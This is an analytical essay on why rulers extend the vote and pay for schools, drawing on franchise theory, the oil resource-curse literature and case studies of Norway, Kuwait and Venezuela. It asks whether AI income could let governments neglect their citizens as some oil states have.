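When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced his bill to widen the vote in 1831, he told Parliament that no one opposed universal suffrage more than he did. He explained, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Britain had seen years of riots, and he wanted to prevent a revolution.

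Grey and others like him offered votes rather than money because, according to Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the poor would not have believed a promise to keep paying. Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year, would have 13 a year after a revolution, and could have 16 if the rich shared as much as they could afford to. The rich pay only in years when the poor are organised enough to revolt. If that happens one year in ten, the family can expect an average of only 10.6 a year once the threat of revolt has passed, so it does better to revolt while it can. But if the poor can vote, they can set the taxes themselves every year and give each family its 16, which removes the family's reason to revolt.

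The poor are more likely to win the right to vote if they can threaten revolt only occasionally than if they always can. If they could threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, they would average 14.8 without the vote, and the rich could prevent a revolt with money alone. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state before real democracy.

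This implies that workers who expect AI to replace them, and expect to lose their power to disrupt the economy soon, should distrust any promise of a permanent income. They should ask for a share of political power or of the machines while they can still insist on it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, though, the rich can never take back the vote once they have extended it.

Britain fits their account fairly well. The electorate rose from 1.4 million to 2.52 million after the reform of 1867, which followed a sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park. The rival explanation, that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli wanted grateful new voters, fits less well. The reform enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where his party was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election.

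Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked for the same pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938. They could not observe how much each government feared revolution, so they used revolutionary events in other countries as a measure of the threat. Each additional event was associated with a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform, which would raise a 5 per cent chance of reform in a given year to about 8 per cent. Foreign revolutions might also have spread democratic ideas, but they controlled for many other influences, including education and war.

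The theory does much worse as a general account of democracy. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, studied 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800 and judged whether each one fitted any of five theories in which rulers share power on purpose. He averaged the results over eight definitions of democratisation:

| Why rulers might share power | Cases that probably fit |
|---|---|
| To make a lasting promise to redistribute and so avoid revolution | 5% |
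| To motivate people to fight | 5% |
| To win support for the ruling party | 5% |
| To reduce patronage | 2% |
| To end a long deadlock between groups | 16% |
| At least one of these | 29% |

In about three-quarters of cases, the rulers had made at least one serious mistake that helped bring about democracy. Augusto Pinochet, the dictator of Chile, called a referendum he expected to win. Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's military government, started a war and lost it.

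These are one scholar's judgements, and calling something a mistake requires judging what would have happened otherwise. A second reader who coded 14 of the cases mostly agreed with him. The 5 per cent figure also comes from a strict test, which counts only cases with a deliberate promise to redistribute. Treisman found that unrest was common before democratisation, which matters because a ruler loses power through a mistake only if someone is in a position to exploit it. In another paper, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues concluded that democracy does not consistently reduce inequality, which also counts against the idea that redistribution was the purpose of the bargain.

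Popular pressure helped to widen the vote in Europe, but rulers elsewhere seldom made the calculated exchange that the theory describes. Only some of that pressure came from people's work. A passage from Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, which *Thought Provokers* quotes, lists strikes alongside demonstrations, riots and revolution. A strike does harm only if nobody else can do the work, so AI could make strikes useless. A crowd can threaten a ruler whatever its members do for a living, at least until machines can do the work of the ruler's guards.

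The theory that did best in Treisman's test hardly involves workers. Olson, too, thought that democracy arose where no group could overpower the others, as in England in 1689, when the factions that had removed the king agreed on a parliament that included them all. Whether such a deadlock lasts depends on whether AI leaves military power divided among rivals or gives one of them the means to defeat the rest.

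### A small model of the ruler's choice

Mobutu's problem, that growth may cost a ruler his position, can be combined with Olson's idea of a stake in output. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A ruler chooses how open to make the country and wants the highest expected revenue:

R = q(o) · t · Y(o)

Here o is openness, q is the ruler's chance of staying in control, t is a fixed tax rate and Y is national output. Output depends on technology, machines and people:

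Y = A(o) · F(K, h(o)L)

K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and h is how skilled and healthy they are. A measures how well the country uses its resources, which depends partly on technology. Openness raises A because new firms can enter with better methods, and it raises h because people invest more in skills when they can keep what they earn. But openness lowers q because people who can organise freely may remove the ruler.

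When quantities multiply together, their small percentage changes add up. Let e_A, e_h and e_q stand for the proportional rise in A, the rise in h and the fall in q as openness increases by one unit. A 1 per cent rise in h does not raise output by a full 1 per cent, because the machines are no better than before. It raises output by s per cent, where s is the labour share if employers pay workers what they add to output. More openness therefore raises the ruler's expected revenue when

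e_A + s·e_h > e_q

Suppose that e_A is 0.05, e_h is 0.30 and e_q is 0.15. The ruler's best choice then depends on the labour share:

| Labour share | Gain in output (e_A + s·e_h) | Loss of control (e_q) | Ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.215 | 0.15 | open |
| 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | no difference |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | close |

In a hypothetical country with an output of $100 billion and a tax rate of 20 per cent, the ruler is almost certain to stay in power. A reform that raises openness by a tenth of a unit increases A by 0.5 per cent and h by 3 per cent, but cuts the ruler's chance of staying in power by 1.5 per cent. With a labour share of 0.55, the reform brings in about $430 million in extra tax, which exceeds the expected loss of about $300 million from the greater risk of being overthrown. With a labour share of 0.10, it brings in only $160 million, which is less than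 the expected loss, so the ruler is better off without the reform.

The country would still gain $800 million a year from that second reform, so open institutions can keep making a country richer even when its ruler no longer profits from them.

The result assumes that openness helps mainly through people's skills. If e_A were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the ruler would gain from opening up even if labour counted for nothing. The ruler's gain in that case would depend on whether free entry and open criticism still improve an economy that machines run.

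The labour share can also mislead. Planters in Barbados paid their slaves no wages, but their income depended entirely on the slaves' work. There, s has to measure how much output depends on labour, whatever the workers receive. Although s would be high, the planters did not open up, because they forced the slaves to work and had little use for the slaves' skills. In the model, e_h was small for them and e_q was large.

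The theories about soldiers and revolts mainly concern e_q. Earl Grey believed that widening the vote would make the existing order safer. If he was right, e_q was negative and reform benefited rulers whatever happened to output. If AI made strikes harmless and conscripts unnecessary, opening up might no longer make a ruler safer. The example, which keeps e_q fixed, would then understate the change. But a ruler with a loyal robot police force might also feel secure enough to tolerate a free press, which would lower e_q.

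### What the model leaves out

Openness usually affects the tax rate. A parliament can refuse to approve taxes, which gives a ruler another reason to avoid having one. But citizens may agree to pay more when they control the money. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, according to Acemoglu and Robinson. Democracy brought the state much more revenue, but its old rulers could no longer spend it as they liked.

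Few countries have a single ruler. A merchant in a ruling coalition would lose a trading monopoly under free entry and receive only a small share of the resulting growth. By Olson's arithmetic, a group that earns 1 per cent of national income gains from taking more until each extra dollar it takes costs the country a hundred. A coalition of such groups may resist openness even when a single ruler would accept it.

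Foreign rivals, however, can give a ruler a reason to favour growth, because a ruler whose country falls behind may lose a war and, with it, control. Olson cites a finding that democracies have been about twice as likely as dictatorships to win wars. Fear of a stronger neighbour could lead a ruler to keep institutions open even when labour's share of income is well below one-third.

Schooling also takes a long time to benefit a ruler. A child who starts school this year will not pay much tax for fifteen or twenty years, while a newspaper can embarrass the government tomorrow. An insecure ruler might therefore ignore most of the gain from skills, even in an economy that depends on them. AI would then remove a benefit that the ruler was already mostly ignoring.

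### What happens to wages if AI can do everything?

The model treats the labour share as given. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the labour share falls to zero in the long run, but wages do not. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. Employers will then pay a person no more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. They will still pay something, because computing power is scarce and a person who does the job frees some of it for other uses.

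Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality and judging court cases. He argues that all bottleneck work will end up automated, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with ever more machines. Humans may keep some supplementary work, but only where they do it for less than the compute would cost. He counts policing and national defence among the likely bottlenecks. If he is right, rulers will eventually be able to do without human police and soldiers.

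In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck and output ends up proportional to Q + H, where Q is total machine compute and H is the compute needed to replace every human worker. Workers receive H/(Q + H) of national income. If Q were twice H, their share would be one-third, the point at which the ruler in the example stops gaining from openness. If Q were nine times H, it would be 10 per cent.

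Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people come to roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. A 2023 estimate put the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹. Machine compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold from that level to match human brains, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. The comparison could be far off in either direction, because an AI may need many more or many fewer operations than a brain to do the same work.

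Restrepo proves that wages as a whole end up at least as high as before AGI. He imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could work as people did before and produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, they must earn at least that much outside the zone, or the economy could produce more by sending them there. Individual workers can still lose badly. If compute is plentiful and the limit on automation is knowing how to automate a job, pay can collapse as soon as someone finds out how. If compute is the main limit, workers move gradually from one task to another.

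AI can give a ruler much more to lose by sharing power, even if workers remain just as useful to the ruler. Suppose that a country's workers earn $55 billion both before and after AI, while total output rises from $100 billion to $550 billion, so the labour share falls from 55 to 10 per cent. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, a power-sharing reform that makes workers 3 per cent more skilled brings the ruler $330 million in both cases. But the reform also lowers the ruler's chance of staying in control by 1.5 per cent. Because tax revenue has grown from $20 billion to $110 billion, that now costs the ruler $1.65 billion instead of $300 million. The reform improves technology too, but that adds only another $550 million.

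A ruler in this position might keep paying for schools and clinics while refusing to share power. It is less certain that schools would still be worth their cost. Under AGI, a skill is worth the cost of the compute needed to copy it, however long a person takes to learn it. Ten years of medical training might raise someone's wage less than a talent for repairing old pipes. In that case, even a ruler who taxed wages would have little reason to train doctors.

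Restrepo's conclusions depend on strong assumptions. AI has to be able to do all work at a finite cost, including physical work and care, and compute has to grow without limit. If machines could not do some essential job, the people who did it would become more valuable as everything else grew, and labour could keep a large share of income. The guarantee about total wages also requires constant returns to scale, so that a small group can produce as much per person as a large one, and that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If people also need land or energy, they have to compete with machines for it. Restrepo thinks this would do limited harm, since AI would help expand the supply of both, and he shows that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise.

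He also assumes competitive markets, the assumption that matters most for how rulers behave. In his model, workers can turn down low pay because they can always go back to producing in the old way. The colonists who took Black farmers' land in South Africa removed that choice. A ruler who controlled both the compute and the land could do the same, and nothing in the model would keep wages at their old level. The wage guarantee therefore holds only where people already have secure property and the freedom to work for themselves.

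## What happened to states that live on oil instead of taxpayers?

The governments of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and several other oil exporters already get most of their money without needing their citizens to work, because a few engineers and technicians, many of them foreigners, can bring it in. If rulers share power and pay for schools because they need productive people, rulers in these countries should have stopped doing both.

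Rulers of states that live on oil have mostly kept power to themselves, but they have continued to pay for schools. Since about 1980, oil has probably helped dictators stay in office, although much of the evidence comes from the Arabian Peninsula. Oil has not generally made countries poorer. Writers often cause confusion by using "resource curse" for both the claim that resource wealth makes governments less accountable (the political curse) and the claim that it slows the economy (the growth curse). A country can suffer from either without the other, and the evidence for the political curse is much better.

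### No representation without taxation

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He meant a state that receives large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. According to Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013), Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states where the rents come from abroad and go straight to the state, and where only a few people help produce them while everyone else distributes or spends the money.

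Giacomo Luciani and other writers of the 1980s called these countries "allocation states", because their governments mainly distribute income instead of collecting it. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces how these writers arrived at the formula "no representation without taxation". A government that gives its people money does not have to bargain with them as it would if it needed theirs. Nimah Mazaheri adds, in *A political scientist examines the region for clues about past political patterns* (Tufts Now, 2023), that very few people in these countries can work in the oil industry, so its benefits reach the rest only through the government. That is likely to make them think better of the authorities.

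Michael Ross turned these ideas into a statistical question in a 2001 article, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* Bergougui and Murshed (2020), in *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus*, list the three ways in which he thought it might:

- **The rentier effect.** The government keeps taxes low and spends freely on patronage and public services, so fewer people demand a say.
- **The repression effect.** Oil pays for a stronger police force and army.
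- **The modernisation effect.** Income rises without moving people into the industrial and office jobs in which they would be more likely to push for democracy.

The modernisation effect has the most to do with work. When a country grows rich through manufacturing, its people usually become more educated, more specialised and harder to rule by force. Oil can make a country rich without changing its people in these ways.

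The best direct evidence for the rentier effect comes from studies within countries. In his review, Ross (2015) describes an experiment by the political scientist Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in the Indonesian district of Blora. A "taxation" treatment made villagers monitor officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not. Surveys from 15 African countries also link rising resource income to a belief that the state enforces taxes less, and to weaker demand for democracy. Comparisons between countries support the rentier effect too, but Ross calls those correlations somewhat fragile. On repression, Cotet and Tsui found that oil discoveries raise military spending in non-democracies.

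Oil could also prolong a dictatorship without changing what citizens want. Oil revenue makes power more valuable, so rulers try harder to keep it, as did the ruler in the earlier example, whose revenue grew more than fivefold.

But money does not make a ruler safe. The Shah of Iran, whose government was Mahdavy's original example, had enormous oil revenues and still fell to a revolution in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol blamed his failure to rule in alliance with any independent social class. A ruler who can pay everyone may neglect to build a coalition and so have no one to defend him.

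### Does oil keep dictators in power?

In Ross's 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the more a country relied on fuel exports, the less democratic it tended to be five years later. One weakness was that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Another was that Ross measured oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP. The United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but used it at home, so Nigeria appeared richer in oil. Ross later used the value of oil produced per person instead.

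In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, as Acemoglu and colleagues did when they studied democracy and growth. Using data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, they related each year's change in a country's democracy score to its oil income the year before. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, worldwide trends, income, population, civil war and the spread of democracy from abroad. More oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy appeared to fall as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

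Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the plots had no control group. Suppose an oil exporter's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 over three decades, while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. A plot of the exporter alone would show oil and democracy rising together, even though the country might have scored 30 points higher without oil. In the real data, both groups became more democratic after the mid-1970s, and the countries without oil went further and faster, though the gap was smaller than in this example.

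Andersen and Ross also doubted that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries. Nobody produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person a year. Even then, most of the profits from developing countries' oil went to seven Western companies, the Seven Sisters, so rulers could not use that money to buy support. In the 1970s, governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. National oil companies now control about 90 per cent of reserves, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nationalizing Natural Resources*.

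The timing fits this account. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil democratized at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratized more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil income per person as producers, non-producers democratized five times as often.

Missing data made the dispute harder to settle. Researchers usually drop any country-year for which they lack a figure, and dictatorships publish fewer figures than democracies do. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall found that Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become democratic. He restored such cases using multiple imputation, which predicts each missing figure from the rest of the data many times, with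 some random variation, then runs the analysis on every completed data set and averages the results. The range of predictions shows how much uncertainty the gaps create.

The published coefficients measure the effect of oil income on the change in democracy scores over a single year. Dividing them by the rate at which scores return to their usual level gives a rough long-run effect. The table shows this long-run effect for an extra $1,000 of oil income per person, on a democracy scale from 0 to 100.

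| Version of the model | Original data | Missing data filled in |
|---|---|---|
| One effect for 1800–2006 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Separate effect up to 1980 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Separate effect after 1980 | −1.1 | −3.8 |

With the missing data filled in, the overall effect and the effect up to 1980 are both indistinguishable from zero, but the effect after 1980 is more than three times as large as in the original data. At that rate, $5,000 of oil income per person would eventually leave a country 19 points less democratic than it would otherwise have been.

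Imputing missing data did not always strengthen the evidence for a political resource curse. In Ross's 2001 study, the missing cases were mostly autocracies with little or no oil. When Lall included them through imputation, the estimated effect of oil shrank to less than a quarter of its original size, and it became indistinguishable from zero once he allowed for differences between regions. His result for the years after 1980 is more believable because his method does not always find a curse. Still, imputation raised the number of country-years in Haber and Menaldo's main model from 10,195 to 17,206, so much of the evidence now consists of informed guesses.

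The year 1980 is also a somewhat arbitrary dividing line. Andersen and Ross's estimate of −1.1 is not statistically significant by itself, and becomes significant only when they date the change to 1982 or later. In another version of their model, a rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers democracy by 1 point over five years if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They reply that governments took control of their oil gradually, over five or ten years, so no single date is right. They concede that they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Oil prices soared in the same decade, and before the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, there was much less democratisation for oil to prevent.

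Bad government tends to put oil companies off, so the link between oil and dictatorship probably doesn't come from dictatorship causing oil production. Where a possible oilfield straddles a border, companies drill 95 per cent more exploratory wells on the side with better institutions. Comparisons that ignore this tend to make oil look better for democracy than it is.

### Is it oil or the Arabian Peninsula?

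In a later book, Menaldo argues that institutions explain the pattern. A state that cannot collect taxes or protect investors turns to oil because it has little else, so reliance on oil is often a symptom of underdevelopment. He thinks oil has, if anything, helped weak states become richer and more democratic.

Smith and Waldner make a narrower case, based on the history of the Middle East, that oil's political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while the Middle East's have not. Most African producers made some progress and then stalled, and in Southeast Asia some became democracies while others remained firm dictatorships. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, democratised around the end of the last century. If oil itself kept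 dictators in power, they argue, its effects should not differ so much between regions.

Smith and Waldner doubt even that part of the evidence, because of what they call survivorship bias. Small principalities on the Gulf coast once depended on outside powers for their independence. Those with valuable oil were more likely to survive as separate states, while those without it were more likely to become part of a larger neighbour. Lists of countries therefore include Qatar and Kuwait but not the poor sheikhdoms that disappeared. On this view, oil explains why Qatar is a separate country, but not why it is a monarchy. After correcting for this bias, they find no evidence of a political curse.

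The objection is a good one, but it doesn't explain everything. Ross points out that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully democratised between 1960 and 2008. Most of the oil-rich countries that never democratised were in the Middle East and North Africa, but others included Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia. An effect of oil after 1980 is still the more likely explanation, although its average size depends heavily on a few monarchies that had much in common besides oil.

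### Evidence from discoveries and geology

Rulers can influence how much oil a country pumps but not how much lies under it, so Kevin Tsui (2011) studied the timing and size of discoveries. He estimates that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its expected path after three decades. He found no such effect in countries that were already democratic. The effect was larger for high-quality oil and smaller for oil that was expensive to find and extract. This suggests that the effect comes from rents, since oil that costs almost as much to produce as it sells for leaves a ruler little to spend.

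However, companies find more oil where they look harder, and they prefer to look in well-run countries. Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, avoided this problem by using maps of sedimentary basins, the sunken parts of the Earth's crust where oil can form. He tested which groups of basins best predicted oil production and settled on a type that forms where two continents collide. He then compared countries that had more of this terrain with others on the same continent, adjusting for features such as mountains, coastline and tropical land.

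Cassidy compared average oil production per person from 1966 to 2008 across 172 countries. Production varies so widely that one standard deviation is about a 70-fold difference. A country with that much more oil scored 0.16 lower for democracy in 2008 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the gap between Kenya and the United States. It collected only half as much tax outside the oil sector, as a share of GDP, and it was more corrupt. Yet its income per person was about 36 per cent higher, roughly the difference between Norway and Ireland. The income estimate is less certain than the others, but Cassidy found no sign that oil had significantly harmed the rest of the economy.

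Smith and Waldner's objection still partly applies to Cassidy's method. Large basins of the kind it relies on lie around the Persian Gulf, so he may partly be comparing the Gulf with the rest of Asia. Countries with more of these basins also had larger Muslim populations in 1950. When he controlled for this, the estimated harm to institutions shrank but remained, and the estimated gain in income grew.

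Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of twelve countries with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of countries that had not had an oil shock and had the most similar earlier histories. After oil discoveries peaked, democracy ended up 8 per cent lower on average in the real countries than in their twins. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change, and Gabon escaped harm during a period of reform. They tested for effects after the peak in discoveries rather than when a country first becomes rich, and they think rulers may guard the remaining oil more closely once new finds become rarer. They did not estimate effects on income.

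Other evidence suggests that oil does most of its political damage in dictatorships. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls do not affect the political system in democracies but tend to make autocracies more autocratic. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) argue in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* that the effect may be reversible.

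Poor democracies may be an exception. In data from Ross's 2012 book, which Lall re-estimated, oil raised the risk that a democracy would collapse after 1980, but the effect was clear only in countries with incomes below $5,000 per person. Citizens there are cheaper to win over, and courts and parliaments are often too weak to stop an elected leader who has money to spend.

### Does oil make countries poorer?

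A 1995 working paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner made the growth curse famous. They found that countries that depended more on natural-resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly from 1971 to 1989. A common explanation was "Dutch disease", in which a resource boom pushes up wages and the exchange rate until factories can no longer compete abroad.

Slow growth does not necessarily mean that resources have made a country poorer. Suppose an oil boom doubles a country's income, after which it grows by 1 per cent a year while a similar country without oil grows by 2 per cent. Twenty years later, the oil country is still 64 per cent richer. A study that began after the boom would record only the slow growth.

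Sachs and Warner also measured how much countries depended on resources, not how much they had. If war destroys a country's factories, oil exports become a larger share of its economy even though nobody has found more oil. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who measured abundance and dependence separately. They found that countries with abundant resources tended to have faster growth and better institutions, and concluded that conflict and bad institutions made countries dependent on resources. Later research has mostly agreed that oil raises GDP and can even benefit manufacturing.

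Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) offered a theory that could reconcile these results, in which ambitious people choose between producing something and grabbing what others have. Where courts are weak, someone may earn more by getting an oil licence from a friendly minister than by opening a factory. More oil then draws talent out of production, and the country can lose more than it gains. Where officials are honest and courts enforce the law, grabbing pays badly and oil money adds to income. When they tested this on Sachs and Warner's data, only 15 of 87 countries had institutions good enough for resources to do no harm to growth.

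Cassidy's results contradict part of this. He found the largest income gains from oil in countries where rulers faced few constraints between 1950 and 1965. These countries also suffered the most damage to democracy and taxation. He used different measures of institutions and treats the comparison as suggestive, and poor countries may have had more room to gain. But if he is right, prior institutions matter more for oil's effect on politics than for its effect on national income. Windfalls can also corrupt the institutions themselves. Ross cites evidence from Brazil that towns receiving larger transfers from the central government became more corrupt and attracted less educated candidates for mayor.

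Higher GDP is also a poor guide to who benefits, because it includes the full value of the oil even if the ruler's family keeps all the profits.

### Norway, Kuwait and Venezuela

The economists James Robinson, Ragnar Torvik and Thierry Verdier wrote, "For every Venezuela and Nigeria, there is a Norway or a Botswana". Three of the best-known oil countries show how differently governments with oil money can treat their people.

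| | Norway | Kuwait | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government when oil arrived | Democracy | Monarchy | Dictatorship |
| Schooling | Long, with good results | Long, with poor results | Expanded, then deteriorated as teachers left |
| Welfare | Universal, with high taxes | Generous to citizens, without income tax | Generous in the boom, then collapsed |
| Political voice | Competitive elections | Elected parliament, suspended in 2024 | Decades of democracy, then authoritarian rule |
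| Economy outside oil | About three-quarters of GDP | Relies on state spending and foreign workers | Shrank severely after 2013 |

Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for about eighty years when companies found a major oilfield off its coast in 1969. It takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax and invests the state's oil revenue abroad through a fund that held roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025. Governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return, currently 3 per cent a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, and most of them work in businesses unrelated to oil, so Norway never became a rentier state in Beblawi's sense. Its experience shows that a democracy can manage great oil wealth, but is little evidence about a state that does not need its people.

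Before oil, Kuwait's ruler relied on money from merchants who had grown rich on pearls and trade, and they expected a say in return. According to Jill Crystal's history of Kuwait and Qatar, oil let the rulers buy the merchants out of politics with a share of the new wealth. Most working citizens now have government jobs. Citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care. In January 2011, days after an uprising drove out Tunisia's president, the emir promised every citizen 1,000 dinars (then about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark national anniversaries.

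Kuwaitis also had an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws, which was unusual in the Gulf. In May 2024, the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Oil had not prevented Kuwait from having a parliament, but the state did not need parliament's consent to raise money.

Kuwait's economy still needs workers, and foreigners do most of the work outside government. They make up about two-thirds of the population and have no vote and little prospect of citizenship. Citizens receive far more, even though the state needs their work less, because their citizenship entitles them to a share regardless of their usefulness to the ruler.

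Venezuela is harder to fit into a simple theory. The country began producing oil under a dictatorship, but became a democracy in 1958 and stayed one for four decades. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil made democracy possible, partly by helping to end military rule. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, after a long economic decline, and he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, gradually took control of the courts and the electoral system.

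Venezuela's leaders also learned that they needed skilled workers to produce oil. In late 2002, much of the state oil company's staff joined a strike against Chávez, and production collapsed. He fired about 18,000 of them, which made the company more loyal but much less skilled. High oil prices hid some of the damage and paid for large social programmes. After prices fell in 2014, the state printed money to cover its spending. By 2020, a teacher's monthly salary was worth only a few dollars. The economy shrank by roughly three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, and nearly 8 million people left the country. From 2017, American sanctions worsened a collapse that was already under way.

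### Do rulers neglect people they do not need?

Equatorial Guinea, which has few people, discovered a great deal of oil in the 1990s and soon had one of the highest average incomes in Africa. Around 2010, roughly one in ten children there still died before age five. Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in 1979, has had little organised opposition to satisfy, and his family has become extremely rich.

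The Gulf monarchies more often pay people off, and they tend to pay more when they feel threatened. During the 2011 uprisings, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and benefits. The package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, so it paid for both supporters and policing.

These rulers educate their citizens too, though often not very well. In 2020, the World Bank estimated that a child in Kuwait could expect about 12 years of school but would learn only as much as a child with between 7 and 8 years of very good schooling. For Norway, the figures were nearly 14 years and about 11. This comparison alone does not show that oil is to blame, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Jordan, which has almost no oil and is far poorer than Kuwait, may be a better comparison. Children there could expect about a year less of school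 than children in Kuwait but learned about as much.

This is what we would expect if rulers provide schools mainly because citizens want them. Parents can see whether there is a school nearby, and a degree may lead to a government job. An employer in a competitive industry would also care whether graduates could do the work, but a ruler who lives on oil loses little if they cannot. Students also have less reason to study hard if the state will hire them anyway. The evidence is too limited to separate these explanations from other problems with the region's schools, but it suggests that when the economic motive for education disappears, the quantity of schooling can hold up better than its quality.

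Oil revenue per citizen helps explain which countries can afford to be generous, but not why Equatorial Guinea did so much less for its people than Kuwait. Kuwait's rulers had to deal with established merchants and, later, an elected parliament, whereas in Equatorial Guinea, Obiang took over after the previous dictator had killed or driven out much of the educated class. People who already had some power when the oil money arrived were better able to claim part of it.

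Even generous payments last only as long as the ruler can afford them and wants to make them. When oil prices fell in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15 per cent and suspended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees, and its citizens had no vote on either decision.

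## Is income from AI like income from oil?

Oil lets some governments fund themselves comfortably without taxing their citizens' work, and AI could let many more do the same. Oil states are a useful guide to how rulers behave once they have such an income, but a much worse guide to who will receive the income from AI. Oil money now goes mostly to the government that controls the land where the oil is found, whereas AI profits may go to a few companies abroad. Most governments would then have less income from work to tax and little to replace it.

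### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, gave the comparison with oil its best-known form. The "curse" is the set of incentives that would lead governments and companies to invest in AI instead of people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling.
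2. AI will do almost all work better and more cheaply than people.
3. Governments and companies will then get their income from AI.
4. Spending on people's education, health and wages will no longer bring a return.
5. Governments and companies will therefore stop spending on people, and most people will become poor and powerless.

The fifth step could be false even if the first four are right. A government that voters can remove has a reason to keep them healthy even if they pay no tax. The conclusion holds only if people also lose their power to threaten those in charge.

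Drago and Laine accept that Norway's institutions protected its people from the effects of oil, but they think few countries have institutions as good. They also discuss autocracies that became generous because they feared revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea made slow progress. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to threats of revolt.

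Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people, they could go back to repression at any time, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. The first two are already true of the Gulf monarchies, which have nevertheless paid for schools and clinics for decades. The third would be new, and it is the strongest reason to expect AI to be worse than oil for people living under autocracies.

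Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's revenue. If the share that rich countries get from AI companies rises towards the Saudi level, they argue, the curse is taking hold. But Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and still serves its citizens well, so the measure can show that a government needs its people less but not that it has begun to neglect them.

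Some readers of the essays objected that AI could make food, medicine and housing so cheap that a little generosity from the powerful would keep everyone comfortable. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would help, but doubt any arrangement is stable for people who have no power in it. Saudi Arabia's cuts in 2020 show how quickly such an arrangement can change, although most Saudis remained far better off than people in Equatorial Guinea.

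### Losing influence without anyone planning it

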